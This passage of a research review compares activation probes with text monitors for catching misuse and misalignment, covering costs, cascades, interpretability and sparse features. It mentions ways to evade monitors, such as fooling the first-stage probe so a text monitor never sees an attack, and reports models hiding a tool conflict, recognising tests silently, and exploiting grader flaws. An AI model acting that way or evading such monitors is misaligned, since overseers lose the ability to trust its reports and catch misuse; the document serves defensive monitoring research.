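How much time a probe saves over a text monitor depends on whether they are monitoring the prompt or the response. A small text monitor can process the prompt at the same time as the main model, so it need not delay the first token. To monitor the response, a text monitor has to wait for some text to appear and then run that text through its own layers. Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe can produce its scores while the main model is generating.

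### Labels, storage and access

Labelling the data to train a probe adds an upfront cost. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled chunks of conversation, and a language model needed several calls to label each one because it worked through a series of questions about the company's policy. If each label took five calls, the labels would cost about as much as running a one-call text monitor on five million chunks. A busy service might recover that cost quickly, but a small one might never recover it. Other probes need far fewer labels. McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 examples, and Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000.

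Storage becomes a problem with long prompts. An activation of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a million-token prompt produces about 16 gigabytes per layer. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe for Gemini on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations didn't fit in their processors' memory. Moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts.

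For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving one layer's activations to disk. Researchers can then try new probe designs on small machines without running the large model again. Saving activations is less practical for a probe that reads all the layers, because each additional layer needs more storage.

A business that buys a model's output from another company has no access to the activations, so it can use a text monitor but not a probe. A text monitor is also easier to change, since its owner can edit the prompt to cover a new policy, while a probe usually needs new labels and another round of training.

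### How accurate are probes beside text monitors?

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes that detect high-stakes conversations on six datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to use software tools. People wrote the text in most of these datasets, whereas GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

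Larger text monitors did better. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could safely block users on its own, but a probe could work as a first filter, where a false alarm only adds some computation.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes. People who checked samples mostly agreed with the labels.

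Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with text monitors of four sizes, all trained to recognise prompts asking for information about biological weapons. They also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which reuses the earlier layers' calculations. The table shows the compute each monitor uses as a share of the main model's. The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

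| Monitor | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% text monitors |
| Probe after an added question about the prompt | 3% | about the same |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | about the same as the 25% text monitor |
| Four text monitors | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% | better with size |

This comparison is more useful than the million-fold ratio. An operator satisfied with the probe's accuracy could get nearly the same accuracy from a text monitor that costs 2% as much to run as the main model. On these figures, the probe is 20 times cheaper than that monitor but saves only about two cents for every dollar spent on running the main model. Choosing the probe over a large text monitor saves more but gives up some accuracy.

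### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for cyber misuse. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with prompted Gemini models given the same text. All the monitors received only what users sent, and the test data differed from the training data in several ways.

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with two probes described earlier, the linear probe that uses the plain mean and the probe with ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests. In the weighted error, a false alarm on everyday traffic again counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

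| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: everyday prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: very long everyday prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
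| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash did, but about twice as many attacks that developed over several turns or that a language model had rewritten.

Kramár and colleagues write in a figure caption that they achieved better performance than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost, but their main results don't support the claim of better performance. Every probe they tested had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The best probe, which was trained on long prompts, had an error of 2.38%. The selected probe beat only the smallest language model, Flash-Lite (3.71%).

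The caption may date from an earlier version of the analysis that gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight. With those weights, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The choice of monitor therefore depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

The change of weights also gave the probes an advantage. Kramár and colleagues chose a new threshold for each probe to suit the weights, but they couldn't do this for the prompted models, which answered only yes or no. They could have done so if the prompted models had given scores.

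The results are good enough for practical use, and Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

In late 2026, Alfano and colleagues reported a much better result for a probe called Iris. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in recorded agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a large open model that they prompted to act as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 300,000 times as many operations per token as Iris.

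Both thresholds were set so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data would raise an alarm. The two monitors could still flag different numbers of harmless chunks within a session.

| On the test data | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

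Iris's 20-point lead comes partly from flagging more chunks of every kind. Iris still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors at equal false positive rates of up to 10%. It scored 0.88 at finding harmful chunks and Kimi K3 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Iris's main advantage is that it locates the harm within a session, which helps an operator who wants to steer the model away from one harmful step and then let it continue. An operator who ends every session that raises an alarm would gain very little from Iris at this threshold. At thresholds that flag 1% of harmless sessions, that operator would gain more, because Iris caught 80% of the harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 65%.

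The text monitors did better than Iris on some other data. Alfano and colleagues tested Kimi K3 and two other models as text monitors on single requests about cybersecurity, and all three did slightly better than Iris at low false positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Iris raised an alarm in 0.56%, and no text monitor raised one in more than 0.09%. The text monitors had an easier task on these sessions because they judged each session as a whole, while Iris could raise a false alarm at any token.

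### Is it fair to compare a trained probe with a prompted model?

Iris was trained on a million labelled chunks, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and a single attempt at each chunk. The same procedure labelled both the training and test data, so Iris could learn its patterns, including any consistent mistakes. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a single-call text monitor in this way without being better than the more elaborate procedure that labelled its data.

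The comparison is still useful for choosing between training a probe and prompting an existing model, as long as it includes the cost of the labels. But it can't show that activations are a better source of information than text, which would require a text monitor trained on the same examples.

When researchers train both, the probe usually performs about as well as a small or medium-sized text monitor, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer recorded attacks than a very small text monitor, and almost as few as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

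McKenzie and colleagues found that a text monitor fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B had a higher AUROC than the probe, while one fine-tuned from the larger Gemma-3-12B had a lower AUROC. They suspect that they hadn't found the best training settings for Gemma. After training on some examples from the test sources, the probe could outperform even a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but they didn't give any text monitor the same extra training.

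Prompted models can also do worse because of a poor prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that some probes did better than prompting. McKenzie and colleagues found that prompting did better than probes that had no extra training. They think the results differ partly because they worked harder on their prompts and tested the probes on less familiar data.

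Tillman and Mossing got their best results by asking the model a question about the text and then applying a probe to its activations. This needed few examples, but the model has to process the question, so the method saves less compute than a probe alone.

### When harm is rare

Harmful exchanges may be even rarer in real traffic than in the earlier examples, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

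If each alarm sent the exchange to a text monitor instead of blocking the user, the text monitor would read only about 1% of the traffic.

Suppose the text monitor has the same error rates, so it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results of blocking an exchange only when both monitors flag it.

| Setup | Exchanges the text monitor reads | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms |
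|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Text monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Probe, then text monitor | 10,089 | 81 | 100 |
| The same, if the text monitor wrongly flags 10% of the probe's false alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 1,000 |
| Probe with a lower threshold, then text monitor | 50,092 | 87 | 500 |

When an alarm requires both monitors to agree, 81 of the 181 alarms are real. The improvement comes from combining the monitors, since the text monitor alone would raise as many false alarms as the probe alone.

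The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third. Both monitors may wrongly flag a harmless question about poisons for the same reason, and the second monitor helps less the more their mistakes overlap.

The second monitor also misses some of the harmful exchanges that the probe catches, and it never receives the ones the probe misses. In the last row, the operator lowers the threshold so that the probe catches 97% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 5%. Together, the two monitors then catch 87 harmful exchanges instead of 81, but the text monitor has to process five times as much.

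### Cascades

This arrangement, in which a cheap monitor decides the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one, is a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues write its cost as

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first monitor, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first one passes on. They leave out the harmful exchanges because these are too rare to affect the cost. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second monitor costs 100%, and the probe passes on 5% of exchanges, the total is 5.1%.

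Cunningham and colleagues put a moving-average probe in front of their largest text monitor, which cut the compute needed for monitoring by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. At some settings the two together were slightly more accurate than the large monitor alone, because the probe filtered out harmless prompts that the large monitor would have flagged.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the middle of the range to a text monitor, then averaged the two monitors' scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same AUROC as using that model on all of them. Adding the probe even improved on text monitors that were less accurate than the probe, which suggests the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. Adding the probe did not improve on the best text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B,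 but came close with much less compute.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe classifies an exchange as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and harmful if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the exchanges in between. At the best setting, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. They compared threshold settings on the test data, so the best setting probably looks a little better than it would in use.

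The paper's cost figures for this cascade are hard to reconcile. In one place, the best setting passes 8% of queries to Flash, and in another it passes about 3%. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every query cost the same, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and passing on 3% about a thirtieth.

One possible explanation is that the cascade already beats Flash when it passes on about 2% of queries, but reaches its lowest error when it passes on more. Another is that cost may depend on prompt length. The tests include prompts of nearly a million tokens, so 8% of queries could account for 2% of the cost if they were mostly short. On any of these figures, the text monitor does less than a tenth of the work it would do alone.

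### A cascade for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests a cascade on real traffic. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a text monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text monitor score

The probe's score therefore still carries slightly more than half the weight in the cases it passes on. Anthropic says it combines the scores because the probe and the text monitor ranked attacks less similarly than two text monitors did, and because together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

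The table compares this system with three earlier ones that had no probe. Anthropic paid people to try to get answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text monitors for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
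| One text monitor for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the second, but only part of that saving comes from the probe. Anthropic had also switched to a newer text monitor and made its software more efficient, which cut compute by a factor of three. Running the newer text monitor on all traffic would therefore take about 50 on this scale, so the probe itself reduced compute about 14-fold, from 50 to the reported 3.5. This is close to what a month-long trial that began in December 2025 would predict. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75.

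The small text monitor in the third system saved much less. It cost about a third as much as the larger one and read all the traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the system's cost even though it passed on only a tenth of what it read. Reducing the traffic a first stage passes on saves little unless that stage is very cheap to run.

The security results are encouraging, but the last three systems had only one to five high-risk vulnerabilities each, so chance could easily explain the differences between them. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it. At its refusal rate of 0.05%, it would refuse 500 of a million exchanges. If 100 of those million were harmful, at least 400 of the refused exchanges would be harmless.

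Attackers can bypass the text monitor in a cascade by fooling the probe, since a prompt that the probe classifies as harmless never reaches the text monitor. Cunningham and colleagues raised this concern in 2025, when nobody had yet attacked their probes directly. The later trial is more reassuring because people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

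OpenAI uses more layers to watch for misbehaviour by its models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and, finally, people who respond.

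## Does knowing the mechanism make the predictions better?

When one of OpenAI's activation probes raises an alarm, the reviewers can't see why, and nearly all the monitors described so far have the same limitation. People who knew how a model normally reaches its answers could check whether it had reached a new answer the same way. They might also be able to tell when a monitor would stop working.

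Knowing the mechanism has improved predictions on a few simple tasks, mainly when the prompts changed. It has helped much less on broad tasks, where researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. Sparse features, which many researchers hoped would bring some of the same benefit with less work, have mostly done no better than ordinary probes.

### Proposing, locating and testing a mechanism

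Researchers looking for a circuit first propose an algorithm the model might be using. They then look for where the model stores each intermediate result, and change the stored value to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

A simple algorithm for answering the question "Does the following item cost between $2 and $8? Item: $10." would check that the price is above the lower limit, check that it is below the upper limit, and answer "yes" only if both checks pass. If a model works this way, its activations should contain the result of each check.

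To test this for the upper limit, researchers run the model on two prompts. The first has the $10 item, which fails the check, so the model answers "no". The second has a $5 item, which passes. They then run the first prompt again, but replace the part of its activation that seems to hold the upper check with the same part from the second prompt:

a′ = (I − P) a₁ + P a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two prompts' activations at the same layer and token. The matrix P keeps only the directions that seem to hold the check, and I − P keeps everything else. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second one holds the check. If a₁ is (0.7, −1.2) and a₂ is (0.1, 0.9), then a′ is (0.7, 0.9). If the researchers have found the right place, the model should now answer "yes", even though the prompt still gives a price of $10.

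The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer shows how well the algorithm describes the model. A computer search can find the directions by adjusting P until the swaps work as often as possible, but a person usually has to think of the algorithm. A successful swap is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because it shows that later layers use the information stored in those directions.

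### Information that the model does not use

An activation can hold information that no later layer uses. Later layers respond to some directions in the activation and are largely unaffected by others, while a probe can use any direction that improves its predictions.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared what probes could read with what affected the output. The experiment used six models from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight of those points. Each task was short and had one right answer. Some tasks included a distraction or went against what the model would normally predict.

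By training step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could recover the correct label with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' outputs were far less informative. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the end.

Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's direction and measured whether the right answer became more likely relative to the most likely wrong answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no different from that of equally large pushes in random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the right answer less likely. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

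A model at step 1,000 has learned very little, so the early probes were probably detecting traces of the prompt, as probes could on the untrained layers of the digit-recognition network described earlier. But if pushing the activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. A probe's weights are chosen to predict, and some of them may only cancel noise. If one number contains the signal plus some noise and another contains the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Pushing along that probe's direction also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the answer.

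Small effects would also have been hard to detect. In the two largest models, random pushes typically changed the score more than any push along a probe's direction did anywhere in the experiment. A repeat on two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

Xun concludes that the evidence supports using probes to detect behaviour more than to control it. Monitoring could still fail when the inputs change, because a signal the model doesn't use may stop accompanying the behaviour.

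### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested that worry directly. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks:

- saying whether a price falls within a range
- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, the grammatical task whose circuit researchers described in 2022
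- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

Two changes to each task made the model less accurate without changing the right answer. The model answered half of the test cases correctly.

An ordinary probe on the last prompt token did well on familiar prompts, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. The table compares its results after each change with those of the same kind of probe applied where the mechanism stores its key result.

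| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Probe on the last prompt token | Probe on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | lira sign instead of dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Price range | typos | 96% → 80% | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Names | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Names | reworded as a question about a story | 98% → 71% | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Cities | prompt partly in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.808 | 0.910 |
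| Cities | both worked examples from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| MMLU | options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 65% → 60% | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| MMLU | extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter | longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| Harry Potter | reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.648 | 0.650 |

In the last four rows, the mechanism's key result is at the last prompt token, so the two probes read the same place. In the other six, reading the mechanism's key result instead of the last prompt token raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81. The two probes have the same design and labels, so this is fairly clean evidence that knowing where to probe helps. But it helped little with the lira sign, where both probes had scored 0.955 before the change.

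Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. For the price task, it works as follows:

1. Take a verified prompt, one that the model answered correctly through the known mechanism. Suppose the range is $2 to $8 and the item costs $10, so the upper check fails and the answer is "no".
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer. Suppose the range is 3 to 9 lira, the item costs 12 lira, and the model wrongly answers "yes".
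3. Work out what the mechanism must have stored if it produced that answer. A "yes" requires both checks to pass.
4. Copy the upper check from the new run into the verified run. If the check passed, the verified answer should change to "yes".
5. Repeat this with other verified prompts, and do the same for the lower check.

The score is the share of k swaps that give the expected answer:

score = (number of expected answers) / k

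If the upper check correctly failed for the 12-lira item and the model said "yes" for some other reason, the verified answers stay at "no", so the score is low and the method predicts an error. If the model stored the result only weakly, only some of the verified answers change, and the score falls in between. But if the check itself wrongly stored a pass, the swaps would work as expected and the method would miss the error.

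With the lira sign, the AUROC of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, while that of the last-token probe fell from 0.955 to 0.627. This form of counterfactual simulation needs a rule for finding the "yes" or "no" in the model's answer. A version that compares the probabilities of the answer's first tokens needs no such rule, but its AUROC fell from 0.790 to 0.624.

Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 with Chinese names and above 0.93 on both changed versions of the city task. It was the best method in eight of the ten conditions, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 14% over earlier methods. But on the longer Harry Potter passages, the probability that the model gave to its answer was a better predictor, scoring 0.931 compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation.

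In the city task, the model was right 89% of the time when both worked examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. With that drop in accuracy, the AUROC of the model's confidence in its first tokens fell from 0.90 to 0.69, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

On MMLU, knowing the mechanism made little difference. Researchers know something about how the model selects an option, but very little about how it works out the answer to a question on international law or abstract algebra. On the familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the model's confidence at 0.810. With the extra option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and the model's confidence scored 0.770.

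The price task has the opposite problem. Its mechanism is easy to describe because the task is easy, and a few lines of code could check the model's answer directly. The results show that knowing the mechanism can improve predictions, but the improvement is largest on tasks where it is least needed.

Counterfactual simulation is also slow, because the model has to write a new answer for every swap. Answers to the price question needed up to 98 tokens, so ten swaps could take almost 1,000, while a probe can score the prompt before the model writes anything. Huang and colleagues left the method out of their tests on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it required.

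One advantage of the method is that it needs no examples of wrong answers. In this respect, it resembles ARC's proposal to flag answers that the model reached for unusual reasons, though in this method people supply the explanation. It also has a similar weakness, since it would raise a false alarm when the model solves a new prompt correctly but in a different way.

### Do sparse features make better probes?

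Finding a mechanism by hand for every behaviour would take far too long. Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, offer a shortcut because they break activations into features that people can often recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe that uses only a few relevant features might not rely on coincidences in its training data and so might work better on new inputs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes on sparse features with five ordinary methods, including linear and nonlinear probes. In most tests, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the sparse-feature probes among the options and once without.

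With plenty of balanced training data, a sparse probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including sparse probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Sparse probes also did not improve the average score when there were few examples or when the groups were very unequal in size. In a direct comparison on mislabelled training data, an ordinary linear probe did at least as well as a sparse one.

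The sparse probes often did worse than linear ones on eight tests with changed inputs, such as text in another language. One reason was that they used some irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature that responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUROC on that task rose by 0.02.

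Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999. Probes using about 20 sparse autoencoder features did almost perfectly on familiar data but worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

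The linear probe's score was already nearly perfect, so this test could show only whether sparse features did as well. A second, more informative comparison used a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. The probe's AUROC on the new jailbreaks fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

The features were useful for checking the data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless requests very well because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed the dataset, which probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems, such as finding the ordinary text that a standard probe scores highest.

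Work from 2026 is mixed on whether knowing the mechanism improves predictions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse features to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is closer to anomaly detection than to predicting a particular failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail when familiar features appear in new combinations, so switching between them would not solve the problem.

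### Detecting errors from the shape of a circuit

Sparse features alone don't include the connections between features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used those connections to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B.

They first replaced each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using a small number of active features. For each reasoning step, they then drew an attribution graph, which links input tokens, features and possible output tokens according to how much each contributes to the next. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write the contribution of feature s to feature or output t as

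A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the feature is and w(s→t) is how strongly it affects t. A feature with an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues kept the parts of each graph that accounted for around 80% of the influence on the output. They described the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the layers they were in and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong. The table gives its AUROC on three kinds of problem.

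| Method | Logical expressions | Arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Best method that uses no circuit | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Circuit statistics | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit statistics helped on all three, but they would still be a poor way to detect errors in word problems. Catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging 80% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for arithmetic.

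The linear probe may also have been a weak baseline. It averaged the activations over each step and did little better than chance, whereas probes in other studies have predicted mathematical errors quite well. Those probes mostly predicted whether a whole solution would be right, which may be easier.

The classifier works without anyone understanding the graphs. It learns which statistics tend to accompany mistakes, much as an ordinary probe learns which activations tend to accompany them. Zhao and colleagues later examined individual features to understand the mistakes, and corrected some of them by changing those features. They also found that the warning signs differed greatly between kinds of problem, which suggests that each kind would need its own classifier.

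Like most circuits, each graph explains only one predicted token, and it describes a modified copy that only approximates the original model. A long response would need many graphs, and Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation to be a practical monitor.

Shen and colleagues reduce the work by tracing only tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next. They compare the traced circuits with the activations for the written sentences to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A large mismatch suggests the reasoning is misleading. The method did better than earlier detectors on four datasets, but the labels in those datasets are based on outward signs of misleading reasoning, because nobody has a complete record of the real process.

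### Describing activations in words

An investigator may not need a complete circuit if a rough description of an activation is enough to suggest what went wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) produces such descriptions with two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

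Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is the share of variation explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |a − â|²) / (average of |a − ā|²)

Here a is the original activation, â is its reconstruction and ā is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Before this training, the two copies learn from summaries written by another model, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. This training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

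Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. In five of these conversations, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

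The researchers chose conversations in which the switch had happened, so although the early mentions look like a warning signal, the result doesn't show how often the descriptions mention a language when no switch follows.

The descriptions can also guide more careful work on circuits. In another case, the researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than one for numbers ending in 92.

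The researchers checked more systematically for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. This check flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the rates as useful for comparing evaluations, but don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model recognises the test 20% of the time.

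They also gave the descriptions to an AI agent investigating a model trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader. The agent could tell that the model had been trained this way without seeing the training data. Sparse features didn't reliably help the agent, whether or not it could search the training data.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they may name a king whom the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable, and so are claims that reappear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Readers can easily check a claim about the text, but they may have no way to check one about what the model was planning.

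The method takes too much compute to run as a constant monitor. It generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions also do not show how one activation leads to the next, so they do not explain the mechanism.

### How much understanding is enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks partial understanding is enough for much of the work that matters. In a companion piece to its pragmatic vision, the team says that interpretability is good at finding qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. For example, if a model puts a security hole into a company's monitoring software, the developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They could find out from evidence about that one incident, without proving anything about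 the model in general.

The price task supports Gao's argument for full explanations, that nobody can tell when a poorly understood method will fail. Nobody could have predicted from the probe's AUROC of 0.955 that a different currency symbol would ruin it, and a method based on the mechanism handled the change much better. But this is only one simple task, and the gains on MMLU suggest that knowing a small part of a mechanism may not help much.

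Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting complete explanations. They compare language models to other complex systems such as the weather, which nobody explains by following each small part. An explanation short enough for a person to understand may leave out too much to be reliable. They prefer to study patterns across the whole model, which is closer to how probes work.

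The sparse autoencoder results fit this view, since a linear probe could find a direction for harmful requests that a few features did not capture, but they also fit a less pessimistic one. Smith and colleagues think that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, and also that their autoencoders may have learned the concepts badly. Better tools could solve only the second problem.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that even if a company's researchers correctly concluded from a model's activations that it was working against them, they might not be able to persuade anyone else. Executives and officials would have to trust a method that few people understand, and acting on its results could be very expensive. They would find it much harder to dismiss something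 the model had visibly done.

On this argument, a better account of the mechanism would help only if outsiders could check it. Investigators can still use evidence from activations to find more convincing evidence. In the case of the unexpected Russian, descriptions of Claude's activations led to faulty training examples that anyone could read.

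## Why do probes fail on new inputs and new model versions?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. That may be the behaviour itself, or only wording, a topic or a format that happens to go with it, and the difference may not show until the inputs change. Several probes described earlier did much worse on unfamiliar inputs. The price probe did badly when lira replaced dollars, the Gemini probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, and the loop probes gave fewer early warnings on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on.

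A probe can also fail on familiar inputs after a developer fine-tunes the model, because the activations change while the probe's weights stay the same. More varied training data helps with unfamiliar inputs, and a correction that takes little compute can often repair a probe after a small update to the model.

### Learning the wrong difference

Suppose an engineer trains a probe to detect false statements, and every false statement in the training data happens to contain the word "not". The true statements are like "Paris is in France", and the false ones are like "Rome is not in Italy".

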